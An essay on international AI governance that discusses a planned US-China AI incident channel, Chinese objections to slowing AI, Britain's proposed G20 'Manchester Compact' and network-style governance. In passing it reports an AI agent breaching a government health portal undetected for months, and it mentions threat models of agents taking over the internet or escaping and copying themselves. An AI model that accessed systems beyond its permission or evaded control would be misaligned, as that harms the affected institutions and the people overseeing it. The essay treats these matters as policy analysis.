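Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the United States and China could use the channel, each government would need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to do it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders. Berkowitz (2026),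 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that when the governments announced the channel, they had not said what would qualify as an incident or what each would tell the other.

The domestic step may be the weakest. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. A hotline between presidents would not have helped during those three months, because nobody who could use it knew about the breach.

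The government receiving the call might also doubt the caller, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack would have good reason to blame a runaway agent. To be convincing, the American side would have to supply something that an attacker would not, such as the agents' activity logs or help shutting them down. That could reveal how a company's systems work, so officials would need to decide beforehand what they were willing to share.

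One side may also refuse to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Since the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it in the same way. The link to trade also has an advantage. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency, and trade brings their senior officials together several times a year.

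Some people close to the Chinese government want more than a telephone line. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries an agenda for the November talks from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what would happen to a side that failed to report one. The account also proposed bringing more countries into the discussion.

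A duty to report accidents, with consequences for failing to report, would be a small but binding rule. It would not require either country to slow its research or admit an inspector. Each country would learn most about the other from reports of accidents it could not have discovered on its own.

### Chinese objections to slowing down

DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that prominent Chinese specialists at a forum in Hong Kong in early December rejected the calls by Amodei and Altman for slower development. Both men had returned to the subject in essays on 30 November. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee for AI, said that development mattered more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own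 goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, argued that evidence and market conditions should set the pace, not appeals from powerful people with their own interests.

These objections come from advisers and academics, and their government may take a different view. The objections are also fairly narrow. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, said that AI had already begun to improve itself. Gong proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory accident reports, both of which Amodei also wants.

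Gong may have conceded more than intended with the aviation comparison, because aviation regulators ground aircraft as well as collect crash reports. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, China's regulator was the first to ground the model. A similar AI regulator would sometimes have to order a developer to stop. Gong and Amodei would still disagree about how much evidence of danger the regulator needed first, but officials can negotiate over that.

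It is still a problem for Amodei's plan, whose last stage depends on agreements with China. If Chinese officials accept common standards but refuse limits on pace, American companies might have to choose between slowing down alone and dropping the limits. A large lead would make slowing down alone easier, because the companies could hold back for as long as the lead was comfortable. It would also give China a reason to suspect that any joint slowdown was meant to preserve that lead.

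In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and promised to share Chinese experience with developing countries. The proposal covers access to AI and common rules, but would not combine research programmes. Three days earlier the Trump administration had published a plan to export American chips, models and standards to allies. Each government would like other countries to join an arrangement it would naturally lead. Both could succeed, which would leave the world with two sets of standards and the most dangerous developers divided between them.

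### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring the two groups of governments together. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself with little or no human direction. He wants the G20, whose members include the United States, China, India and the EU, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street lists four guardrails:

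1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Incident reporting is probably the easiest of these to agree on, since the American and Chinese governments have already accepted the idea and Gong's aviation model includes it. Independent checks would be harder. Burnham's office does not say who would choose the experts. If each country appointed its own, China could accept the rule without letting foreigners into its laboratories, but other governments would have to trust China's findings. If the experts came from abroad, they would be the first international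 inspectors of frontier AI, and the American government might object as strongly as the Chinese government.

The guardrail on control requires that a powerful model reliably do what people want, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. A government cannot order researchers to discover how by next month, the way it can order a company to report accidents. The most it can do is forbid the company to go further until they have, a kind of limit that Trump and Gao reject.

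Under Britain's staged approach, governments would discuss possible international standards first and accept political commitments later. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of the standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries. G20 members normally act by consensus, so the United States and China could each remove whatever they disliked. G20 declarations are also not legally binding.

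The schedule looks slow given the danger Burnham describes. Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months until agents could take over the internet ends in September 2027, when the G20 might still be negotiating. Even so, a compact in 2027 would be very fast by the standards of diplomacy.

### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

By 2019 governments, companies and charities had written many statements of AI principles. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 of them and found that most mentioned transparency, fairness and avoiding harm. But no principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed over what each principle meant and required. A year later Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard examined 36 prominent documents, including Chinese ones. All of them mentioned fairness, and 69 per cent included human control of technology. That category covered several separate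 ideas, such as the right to have a human review an automated decision and the right to opt out of automated decisions.

Counting shared words is a poor way to measure shared norms, because a government can copy a popular phrase to look responsible, and a principle that everyone repeats may have no effect on anyone's budget. Published documents also contain little information about military programmes, where restraint would matter most.

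Even shallow agreement can be useful, though. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept the same practical rule for different reasons. For example, people might support a law protecting an endangered species because they believe animals have rights, because the species might yield a medicine, or because they believe God created it. In a 2020 paper, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues in Britain and China applied the idea to AI, arguing that people from different cultures can cooperate on practical rules without first settling their differences over values.

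Human control of AI looks like a good example of a goal that people can share without agreeing on the reasons for it, since almost every government now says it wants humans to stay in control. An American general might want a human to approve an attack so that someone is responsible for it. A Communist Party official might fear a technology that the Party cannot direct. A safety researcher may worry about an AI that escapes and copies itself.

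But the people who endorse human control do not seem to be talking about the same rule:

| Speaker | What humans should control |
|---|---|
| Bessent | Major military operations |
| Xi | The development of AI in general |
| Burnham | AI systems, especially those that could build themselves |
| Gao | Systems that might exceed their design or change their goals |

Sunstein called this situation an "incompletely specified agreement", in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires in a particular case. Such an agreement can hold a coalition together for years and then fail at the first hard decision. If software proposes 200 targets and an officer approves the whole list in one minute, a human has taken part in the decision but may not have controlled it. Centrum.cz raises a similar doubt about Bessent's announcement, asking whether a commander would have to approve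 each strike or only the operation as a whole.

The 2024 promise about nuclear weapons is closer to a true incompletely theorized agreement, because both sides know roughly what it forbids and each can support it for its own reasons. Compliance is still nearly impossible to check from outside, since a missile launched by software looks the same on radar as one launched by an officer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the broader rule.

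The American and Chinese governments could make human control more definite by starting with cases that leave a record. For example, they might agree to require developers to get written approval from a named person before letting an AI system train its successor, and to keep the document for inspection. Gao and Burnham could both defend that rule. An inspector could check whether the approval existed, though not whether the person understood what they were approving.

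### Networks that bind nobody

Many specialists think a loose network suits AI better than a central authority. Cameron Kerry and three co-authors made this case for the Brookings Institution in 2025. AI changes quickly and affects many fields, so they prefer a set of connected bodies that can try different approaches and learn from one another. In 2024, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly expected a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions, each governing part of the problem, because no single organisation could do everything people want from global AI governance.

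There is also a political argument for networks. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A central authority would achieve little without the United States, which has most of the leading developers, but a network can operate while the country decides its position.

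The usual complaint about networks is that they bind nobody. Members can leave, ignore a recommendation or move to whichever body has the weakest requirements. In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp found that a central organisation could have more political influence and avoid duplicated work, but might be slow, brittle and hard to correct. It would also have to choose between strict rules with few members and weak rules with many. They thought a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but getting stuck with a badly designed one might be worse than having none.

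The record since Bletchley partly supports both sides. The testing network has kept running through a change of name and politics, which a brittle organisation might not have managed, but it has not stopped or delayed any model. The EU can stop or delay models within its own market, but only because its members gave a common regulator that power, and they had been giving powers to common institutions since 1951.

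Banking shows how a network can acquire some force without a merger or a treaty. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint capital standard for banks. Other countries had reason to negotiate because their banks wanted to do business in New York and London. In 1988 the Basel Committee, which brings together banking supervisors from different countries but has no legal authority over any of them, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-adjusted assets. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard, mostly through their own laws and regulations.

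The AI institutes could follow the same route. They would agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and then the EU, Britain and perhaps an American state or a future Congress would require companies to pass the test before selling in their markets. A Chinese developer that wanted those customers would have to comply, whatever its government thought of the network. This would be the sequential membership that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe, with market access as the reason to join.

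Later Basel rules let large banks estimate many of their risks with their own models, and those estimates proved far too optimistic in the financial crisis of 2008. An AI standard that let companies write their own tests would have the same flaw. A rule enforced through sales also cannot cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, or one that an army never puts on the market. Governments would have to inspect one another's development of such models directly, and the United States and China have not yet agreed even on what they would report.
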